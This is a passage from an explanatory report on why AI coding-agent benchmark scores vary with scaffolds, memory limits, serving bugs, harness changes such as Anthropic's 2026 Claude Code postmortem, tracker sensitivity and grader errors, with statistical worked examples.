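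The SWE-bench Verified data are less suited to this analysis because 93 of the 111 models on the leaderboard appear in only one scaffold, and for those models the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the scaffold. Bulut separately analyzed 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. In these runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the particular combination of the two for 5%. With only ten models and ten scaffolds, however, the scaffold's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. When two models ran in the same two scaffolds, changing the scaffold reversed which model scored higher in 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. Individual combinations could still make a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result, 53%, in an agent built by the company EPAM, but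 GPT-4o scored only 26% in that agent, against 38% or 39% in two other scaffolds.

The two findings on Terminal-Bench 2.0 conflict less than they seem to. Variance is measured in squared units, so if models account for 88% of it and scaffolds for 8%, the typical difference between scaffolds is about 30% as large as the typical difference between models. The split also depends on which models the analysis includes. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which used an automatic search to design scaffolds, reached 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% with the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Differences that large account for most of the variance on a leaderboard that lists both large and small models, but they are irrelevant to someone choosing between two of the strongest models, for whom the choice of scaffold matters just as much.

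Zhang and colleagues claim that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks, when the models are of comparable strength. They said in advance that it would count against this claim if analyses like Bulut's consistently found less variation among scaffolds than among models. Bulut did find this, but in data that include models of very different strengths, so the finding does not refute their claim.

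Other studies differ on how much the scaffold matters compared with the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covered eight models and four scaffolds across many benchmarks, and its estimated model effects spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as its estimated scaffold effects. Its equation has no term for specific pairings of model and scaffold, so it can't show whether the best scaffold differs from model to model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, on which changing the scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a single benchmark.

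### Slow scaffolds and time limits

Part of the scaffold effect comes from speed. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent coding models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most eight points across scaffolds, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. When each task has a time limit, an agent that needs many more tokens is more likely to run out of time.

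In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re moved OpenAI's models from Codex to Terminus-2, the standard scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and accuracy on a corrected version of the benchmark fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the budget for each task, and they concluded that the models had lacked time rather than ability.

The official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires five attempts at each task and, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), forbids entrants to change the limits on time, processors, memory or storage. Every entrant therefore has the same limits, but a slow scaffold reaches them sooner.

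### Anthropic's hardware experiment

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that began when the company's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a cluster of cloud computers and got scores that didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

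The cause was how the engineers had enforced the benchmark's specifications for memory and processing power. The software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed allocation for each container in advance and shuts the container down if it reaches a separate kill limit. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends one figure per task, and Anthropic had used it for both settings. If the figure is 2 GB, an agent that briefly needs 2.1 GB to install a package loses its container and fails the task, even if 1 GB would have been enough for the rest of the work. The company that hosts containers for the official leaderboard lets them exceed the allocation temporarily.

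Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, ranging from strict enforcement to no cap at all. It kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same throughout. These are the results at the two ends and at the point where the pattern changed:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | Baseline |
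| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Within about 2 points, not significant (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising memory to as much as three times the specification prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that had been crashing were not on track to solve the task. Raising it further cut the error rate by another 1.6 points and increased the success rate by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would leave more than two points of the increase unexplained. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with plenty of memory could use approaches that fail without it, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

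The memory limit therefore affects which abilities the benchmark measures. One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. Tightening the limit thus shifts the advantage from models that make good use of heavy tools to models that use few resources. Giving every model the same memory does not guarantee a neutral comparison, because the effect of hardware, like that of a scaffold, can differ between models.

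The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each with up to five times the baseline memory, and the score at the top setting was 1.54 points above the baseline. The effect on Terminal-Bench went in the same direction for several Claude models but varied in size, and Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points unless the setups are known to match, though its own launch announcements contain leads that small.

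Anyone can rent a machine with more memory to run the containers, but Anthropic concedes that vendors have an advantage when it comes to the computers that run a closed model. Its engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they did not measure this formally. A vendor can avoid the problem by dedicating hardware to its own tests, which outsiders "can't easily do". An outsider's requests usually compete with those of paying customers, and slow replies use up the time allowed for a task, so the outsider may get a lower score than the vendor even if both run the test properly.

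Later figures suggest that this advantage can be small when limits are generous. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version with 66 tasks, allows more time and gives some tasks more memory and processing power. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the company's own score for Claude Opus 5 as 52.3%, against 51.8% on the public leaderboard. For the older Claude Fable 5, the company's score was lower than the leaderboard's, at 42.0% against 44.5%. Both differences are within the noise.

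### One launch table from September 2026

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models with tables comparing them to rival models. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra listed six models' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in one row. Most of these scores match results published elsewhere, which shows how many different setups the row combines.

| Model | Score in OpenAI's table | Where the figure appears to come from |
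|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | OpenAI's own test, at its best reasoning effort |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | Public leaderboard, using Codex |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | Anthropic's own test, using Claude Code, 15 attempts per task |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | Public leaderboard, using Claude Code, five attempts per task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | Unclear; close to both Anthropic's figure and the leaderboard's |
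| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | Google's launch results |

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, noticed the borrowing on 5 September, when the row contained Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5, so OpenAI seems to have replaced them later.

Astra's lead of 2.1 points over Fable 5.1 is too small to show which model is better. Anthropic gives a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points for its scores. If Astra's is similar, the gap would have to be about five points to be statistically significant. The lead also depends on which version of Anthropic's model appears in the table. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%, three points more than Astra. Sol scored more than 18 points below Fable 5.1, a gap that is hard to attribute to an unfavourable scaffold because the leaderboard ran Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold.

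The same table contains a clearer mismatch on FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 software tasks. Its grader fails an agent for changing any file outside the scope of the request, even if the change is an improvement. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version of the benchmark and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it gave Astra an extra instruction, similar to one in Codex, which included the words "Avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity," and says it did not optimise the wording for the test. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced edits outside the scope, but it reported Fable 5.1's score without one to leave the official evaluation unchanged. Astra's lead of 0.9 points therefore comes from a test in which only Astra had been told to avoid a mistake that Fable 5.1 was known to make. Both companies disclosed what they did, but a reader has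 to compare two long documents to find the mismatch.

All four launches had scores on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest at 75.4%, followed by Astra at 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.7% and Fable 5.1 at 67.4%. Marie points out that these scores come from partly disclosed and sometimes different setups, although they look like entries on one leaderboard. Marie accepts reusing a published score when the source is clear and the method is the same, and considers this sometimes better than rerunning a rival's model in an unfamiliar setup. But Marie objects to giving the new model the latest scaffold and a search for good settings while its rivals keep older results. Scores published under the same benchmark name may not even come from the same test. On AutomationBench, which covers professional office work, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and Meta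 reported 50.3% for the same model.

### Models trained for their own scaffold

Vendors can defend these mixed tables by arguing that each model learned to work in its own scaffold, so a common scaffold would disadvantage some models. *Entries for August 24, 2026* (2026), a blog post by a developer who had spent two months on benchmarking, accepts that an objective measurement has to use the scaffold a model was trained for. The post also says it is "very convenient" for vendors of closed models if everyone agrees that the model and scaffold are inseparable, since nobody could then ask for a comparison of the models alone.

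Several of the results above appear to support the defence, but they do not separate the benefit of training from the quality of the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points in Claude Code, Grok 4 gained at least 13 in xAI's scaffold, and OpenAI's models lost up to 29.9 when they left Codex. Claude Code may be better than SEAL for any model. The defence holds only if Claude gains more from Claude Code than GPT models do, and an evaluator can detect that only by running both model families in both scaffolds. In data that did cross models with scaffolds, Bulut found that the pairing of model and scaffold accounted for only about 5% of the variance.

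*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested the defence more directly with 66 combinations of model and scaffold. The advantage of a vendor's own scaffold changed with the benchmark, and so did the best scaffold for Claude, GPT and two other model families. But the Kimi models did best with the openJiuwen scaffold on all three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the two best results that *Meta-Harness* lists for Claude Opus 4.6 came from the Meta-Harness scaffold and ForgeCode, neither of which Anthropic built. The developers of both scaffolds were competing on that benchmark, however, and *Meta-Harness* could not reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% from the public code.

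The training argument therefore supports reporting how a model performs in its vendor's scaffold more than it supports ranking models by those scores. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for ranking models, and would use leading products such as Claude Code to measure what the best systems can do. It warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test.

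A standard scaffold seems to rank models much as a wider range of scaffolds would. Bulut estimated each model's strength without using any mini-SWE-agent runs, and the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' strength in that scaffold. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.974 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between models' strength in Terminus 2 and their estimated strength across all scaffolds. That correlation is partly due to overlapping data, because the average model had run in only about three scaffolds, including Terminus 2. Both correlations also cover models of very different strengths. They show that a standard scaffold can separate strong models from weak ones, but models two points apart, like Astra and Fable 5.1, could easily swap ranks in a different scaffold.

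## Claude Code in 2026 and other faults that looked like a worse model

Vendors keep changing their scaffolds after releasing a model, and users may notice only that the model seems different. In March and April 2026, some users of Claude Code complained that Claude had got worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem dated 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so developers who called the same models directly got the same quality as before.

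### Three changes in seven weeks

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or repaired | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

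Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared to freeze. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. After complaints, Anthropic called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

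Anthropic also set the length limit deliberately, because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not report in its postmortem how many evaluations it ran. With enough of them, one will show a drop by chance, but a drop of the same size in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

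The deletion of reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see on later turns why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also cache each conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. To make resuming such a session cheaper, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, Claude Code repeated the deletion with every later request, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude also lost the reasoning behind its current step.

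Claude then kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing, much as models did under the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from matching the conversation, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Only the caching change made the program depart from its design, although *Harness regressions are not model regressions* (Bob, 2026) describes all three changes as bugs. Code review and software tests can catch that kind of fault. The other two changes worked as designed, and only measuring answer quality could have shown that they lowered it more than Anthropic expected.

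### Why the cause stayed hidden

The changes overlapped for part of the time and affected different people. The lower default and the caching bug were both active from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April. Users avoided the March default if they had set the effort to high by hand, and they avoided the bug if they never left a session idle for an hour. Two people using the same model on the same day could therefore disagree about its quality and both be right. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from the usual complaints.

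Anthropic's engineers also had trouble reproducing the bug. Staff often used versions of Claude Code built for testing new features, and an experiment on the company's internal servers interfered with the search. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

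Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the reported problems at first either. Bob points out that a typical model evaluation holds the prompt, tools and software fixed and varies only the model, so a fault in the software does not show up in the comparison. The caching bug was particularly easy to miss because a benchmark that starts each task in a new session and runs it without a break is never idle for an hour.

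Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It also promised to gradually roll out any change that might reduce quality.

### How many attempts it takes to detect a three-point fall

Even an evaluation of the right kind can miss a loss this small. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks before a change and 47% after it. If every attempt is independent, the number of attempts needed with each version is

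n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. The result is

n = 7.85 × (0.2500 + 0.2491) / 0.0009 ≈ 4,350,

or roughly 4,400 attempts with each version. An evaluator who made only 500 attempts with each would have about a one-in-six chance of noticing the fall.

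Anthropic does not say whether its 3% means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. A proportional fall of 3% would take the agent from 50% to 48.5%, which is half the size of a fall of three percentage points. Detecting it would need about 17,400 attempts per version, because halving the difference quadruples the number required.

Testers need fewer tasks to detect a decline if they give both versions the same tasks and compare the results task by task. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) calculates this reduction for models that engineers have compressed or sped up. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only the old version solves and *c* the share that only the new one solves. The score falls by b − c, and the variance of the difference on a single task is b + c − (b − c)². Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, add nothing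 to either quantity.

Independent attempts at 50% and 47% differ on half the tasks, which gives the same 4,350 as before. If the two versions differ on only 10% of tasks, the requirement falls to

n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 860.

Ten per cent is typical of the compressed models that Kübler and colleagues discuss, but agents can be less consistent. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found 13% for simple reruns, and at that rate the test would need about 1,100.

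Changed answers alone do not show that a model has got worse. When Kübler and colleagues reran a small Llama model with identical settings, 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving it to different hardware changed 2.7%. Accuracy did not fall significantly in either case. Rounding errors alone can cause such changes, because computers add long lists of numbers in slightly different orders. One compressed version of the model changed 8.7% of answers and lost no measurable accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. That small loss was clearly significant because the test used 25,282 questions and compared the models task by task.

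### Faults in serving the model

A fault can also arise on the computers that run the model, without any change to the user's software or the model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three such bugs.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests by mistake to servers set up for much longer conversations, and the replies were worse. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had a consistently bad experience while others noticed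 nothing. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

A second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

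The remaining bug came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token when temperature was set to zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a different error, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and removed the faulty code there on 4 September. It removed the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug.

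Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging also hides rare faults. Even if every misdirected request in early August had produced a wrong answer, misdirecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered a score of 50% by only 0.4 points. By the formula above, detecting that drop would take about 245,000 independent attempts before the fault and as many after it. This calculation applies to short questions that need one request each. A coding agent sends many requests per task, so each task has more chances of encountering the fault.

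Anthropic promised in September to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Those evaluations can catch a misdirected request, but the faults of spring 2026 were in Claude Code, and the production systems were working normally.

Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, the companies that host them. It averaged four runs for each and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or unfinished answers, in some cases because they enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. Epoch AI also sent a reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The setting never reached Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same there at all three requested effort levels.

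Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if no retry succeeded. If a model would answer 80% of questions correctly, but a random tenth of its requests fail even after the retries, it scores 72%. Epoch AI chose this rule to compare providers. For its own published benchmark results, it almost always clears the errors first. Someone who used the rule to compare models would also be measuring the provider's spare capacity.

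Providers served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. A new model's first independent scores may therefore be too low, and later scores may rise because providers have fixed their servers. Evaluators can use the developer's own API as a reference, but those with private questions may not want to send them to the developer.

Kübler and colleagues found a larger serving fault by accident. When they ran a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters using the serving program vLLM, it scored 17.7%, against 57.2% for the original. The loss was much smaller when they tried some of the same questions on the same compressed files with another program, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. Without the second program, they would probably have blamed the compression.

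### Finding which part is at fault

Switching one part while holding the others fixed also works for products like Claude Code. An evaluator who has an old and a new version of both the model and the harness can run all four combinations on the same tasks. These scores are invented:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 60% | 57% |
| New model version | 64% | 61% |

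A user who receives both updates at once sees the score go from 60% to 61% and concludes that the new model is hardly better. The four results show that the new model raised the score by four points and the new harness lowered it by three. Anthropic released the length limit on the same day as Opus 4.7, so its customers also received both changes at once. When Anthropic later removed the limit and retested both Opus versions, it was comparing the two harness columns in each row.

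If the bottom-right score were 55% instead, the new harness would lower the old model's score by three points and the new model's by nine. This interaction would suggest that the harness suits the new model badly. An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because its estimate includes the noise in all four scores. With 4,400 independent attempts per combination, the standard error is about one point for a difference between two scores and 1.5 points for the interaction. The evaluator should also run the four combinations over the same days, since a serving fault that appeared halfway through could otherwise look like an effect of the harness.

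Calling the API directly helps to distinguish faults in the product from faults in the model. Continuing the invented example, suppose the new model's score in Claude Code fell from 64% to 61% over a month, while its score through the API, with the same prompt and reasoning effort throughout, stayed at 64%. The fault would then be in Claude Code. In April 2026, this test would have correctly located the fault there. In September 2025, it could have wrongly implicated the model, because the faults were in the servers behind the API and direct callers would have seen the decline too. Testing the same model through another cloud company might have revealed the cause, because two of the three bugs did not affect Amazon's and Google's services, and the third, which misdirected requests, was much rarer there.

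Checking whether other models' scores moved at the same time can expose a fault in the test. Fronset's *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved*, from the journal of a commercial benchmark, gives an example from October 2026. Several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, dropped by the same 0.07 on one analysis task. Every model's score fell on another task, which required extracting structure from documents. Separate companies are unlikely to have made their models worse by the same amount at the same time, so a change in the task or its marking is the simpler explanation. A change in the evaluator's machines, such as a tighter memory limit that crashes containers, could also lower every score at once.

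The comparison has to include models that don't share the suspected part. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 both got worse in Claude Code in March, and someone comparing only those two might have blamed the tasks. A model from another vendor, running the same tasks in its own scaffold, would have held steady.

A change in the mix of tasks can cause a false alarm even when the model does as well as before on every kind of task. Bob's monitoring program compared recent grades for Claude Code sessions with earlier ones and found that Sonnet's average had fallen from 0.562 to 0.489. With hundreds of sessions in each period, the fall was far too large to be chance. But the recent period had more short monitoring sessions, which tend to get lower grades, and fewer long coding sessions. When Bob compared each kind of session separately, the decline disappeared.

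An outsider can carry out only some of these checks:

| Check | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Run the old harness | An old release that still installs and works with the vendor's servers |
| Run the old model version | The vendor must still offer it, unless the weights are public |
| Call the API directly | An account, and control of the same prompt and effort settings |
| Try another host | A second company that serves the same model |
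| Compare other vendors' models | Access to those models on the same tasks |
| Find which requests met a fault | The vendor's logs |

Outsiders could have tested some of the 2026 changes. For example, anyone could have compared medium with high effort in Claude Code, because the setting was visible. The September 2025 faults were much harder to identify from outside, because customers could not see which server had answered or which other requests were in the batch. Once a vendor withdraws an old version of a closed model, nobody outside the company can fill in that row of the four-way test, and earlier scores are a poor substitute because the servers may have changed since.

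### What public trackers of decline can detect

Several projects now test models repeatedly after release. LiveNerf, an open-source tracker, began measuring Claude Opus 5.5 about two and a half days after the model's launch in September 2026. LiveNerf's developer, NinjaHawk, first gave the model 2,336 questions four times each (*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2026). The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong. NinjaHawk kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and LiveNerf runs them daily through a fixed version of Claude Code.

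Kübler and colleagues recommend this kind of selection because questions with settled answers add cost without helping to detect a decline. The 78 questions are about 3% of the original pool. If a change affected only questions like these, a 6.6-point fall on the panel would be a fall of about 0.2 points on the whole pool. The selection also picks out questions with faulty or ambiguous answers. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions and found that eight had answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 were ambiguous.

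Opus 5.5 scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither change was significant. LiveNerf can reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points between ten-day periods, so these results rule out a large decline on the panel but not a smaller one.

NinjaHawk also tested whether LiveNerf could detect deliberate changes. Lowering the effort from high to medium, as Anthropic had done in March, reduced accuracy by 4.2 points with a standard error of 3.9, which is indistinguishable from no change. Output tokens fell by 26%, a much clearer sign. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with a standard error of 6.3, so in that trial LiveNerf could not tell the two models apart by their scores, and it could miss a vendor's switch to a slightly weaker model.

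LiveNerf keeps the same version of Claude Code, so it would probably miss faults introduced by a new release, as the caching bug and the length limit seem to have been. It also uses separate questions, whereas the caching bug appeared in long sessions. MarginLab's tracker instead runs coding tasks every day with the latest Claude Code release and Anthropic's strongest available model, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. A faulty release can lower its score, but a fall could equally come from the model or the servers.

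In January 2026, *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a Hacker News post by qwesr123, pointed to a statistically significant fall of about 4% over a month on MarginLab's tracker. The score alone could not show whether the model or another part of the system had changed. Daily results are even less informative, because a tracker that attempts 50 tasks a day has a 95% interval of about 14 points either side of a 50% score. It would need 88 days to collect 4,400 attempts.

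AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes how the tracker monitors daily scores without reacting to every bad day. It applies the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up a score's deviations from its past average and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Random rises and falls mostly cancel out, but a lasting decline keeps adding to the total. The alarm comes some days after the change, so the change is harder to match with a particular release.

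A drop in a model's score close to the date when a vendor announces a change is weak evidence that the change caused it. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks through vendors' APIs each day of a trial in July. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and slipped the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model since release, and *GardenBench* suggests that this may have caused the dip. But a score usually falls after its highest day, even if nothing has changed. On 27 July, Cohere's Command A+ also dropped below two models it had beaten the day before, though Cohere had no part in OpenAI's update.

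Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* follows two vendors' agents on the same coding benchmark. If both agents' scores fell together, the first things to check would be the tasks and the testing machine. If only Claude Code's fell, the cause would probably be on Anthropic's side, but it would be impossible to tell from the scores whether it was the model, the scaffold or the servers.

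Other methods test for changes in a model's output without measuring its quality. Some APIs return token probabilities, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case where users see only the replies. A positive result from either method may be due to new weights, compression or a different system prompt, and the new version may be better than the old one.

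A tracker could better identify the cause of a drop in scores by running each task twice on the same day, once with a fixed release of Claude Code and once with the newest. A drop in both series would point to the model or the servers, while a drop with only the newest release would point to Claude Code. Even with 50 tasks a day in each series, confirming a difference of three points would take about three months if the attempts were independent, which is longer than any of Anthropic's three changes lasted (the longest was 34 days).

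## Graders that mark right answers wrong and wrong answers right

Some of LiveNerf's questions had answer keys that looked wrong, but a grader can make mistakes even when its key is right. It can accept a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false failure). These errors bias a score and can affect one model more than another.

### Four kinds of grader

The simplest grader checks whether the model's answer exactly matches a stored one, so it marks a right answer wrong when it comes in an unexpected form. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives an example. The company's version of a legal benchmark from the firm Harvey treats a document as missing if its filename is slightly wrong, while Harvey's own grader accepts near misses.

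Graders that match text too loosely can accept wrong answers. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and the grader searches the agent's reply for any figures the agent was supposed to give. Chen (2026) points out in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that this search accepts a number inside a longer one, so a reply of 1500 can satisfy a requirement for 150.

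Coding benchmarks usually run a suite of tests on the model's program. A test that requires a function name missing from the task description rejects working programs, while incomplete programs pass if the tests cover only part of the requested feature.

A state check compares the final contents of a database or file system with what the correct actions would have produced. The agent may take any route to that result. But when the correct result is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing can pass, and τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes. Some state checks replay the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. A tool whose reply depends on the time may then respond differently and cause a correct run to fail.

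Reports and slide decks have no single correct form, so evaluators often ask a language model to judge them. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) cites research showing that these judges give higher marks to long, polished answers even when the answers contain factual errors. It also cites evidence that judges do worse when judging models from their own family.

How well an automated judge agrees with people depends heavily on the question it has to answer. *MKA* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, breaks each task into objective checks, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance. Its judge agreed with human raters 96.2% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used partial credit instead. The judge's score was within ten points of a human's in 40% of cases, and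 two humans' scores were that close in 46.7%. A judge can therefore agree with humans as often as they agree with each other and still be a poor guide, if the humans often disagree.

### The observed score and the two error rates

Let *a* be the share of tasks that a model really solves. Let α be the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and β the share of right answers that it fails. The observed score is

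S = a(1 − β) + (1 − a)α.

If a grader fails 10% of right answers (α) and passes 5% of wrong ones (β), a model that solves 70% of the tasks scores 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 64.5%, and a model that solves 90% scores 81.5%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 17 because the grading errors multiply every gap by 1 − α − β = 0.85.

If the error rates are the same for every model and add up to less than one, the ranking stays correct. If they differ between models, the ranking may be wrong. Suppose another model also solves 70% but formats its answers in a way that makes the grader fail 20% of the right ones. It scores 57.5%, seven points below the first model.

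The formula also explains why false failures can go unnoticed for years. They lower a model's score by aβ, so if a grader fails a sixth of right answers, a model that solves 20% of the tasks loses about three points and one that solves 95% loses about 16.

### A score that changed the database

τ-bench's grader records a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it. It then resets the database, carries out the reference solution and compares the resulting database's fingerprint with the agent's. This first verdict is correct, but the grader never restores the agent's version of the database, so scoring the episode again compares the reference solution with itself.

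Chen's own harness scored each episode separately after the session had ended, so even an agent that made no changes and said goodbye passed the database check. To correct the labels, Chen replayed each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool replies matched the originals exactly, which is good evidence that the replays were faithful.

Of 4,320 episodes, 1,244 were mislabeled, all of them failures marked as passes. Correcting the labels lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

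| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Failures marked as passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 70% |

DeepSeek's model went from first place to third. Its original lead of 0.3 points was too small to be meaningful, but its corrected deficit of 8.8 points to Qwen3.7-Plus is statistically significant. If the grader had passed 90% of every agent's failures, that deficit would have shrunk to less than a point, but the order would have stayed the same. The order changed because the grader passed a larger share of DeepSeek's failures. The corrected scores may still be too high, since Chen kept the loose search for figures.

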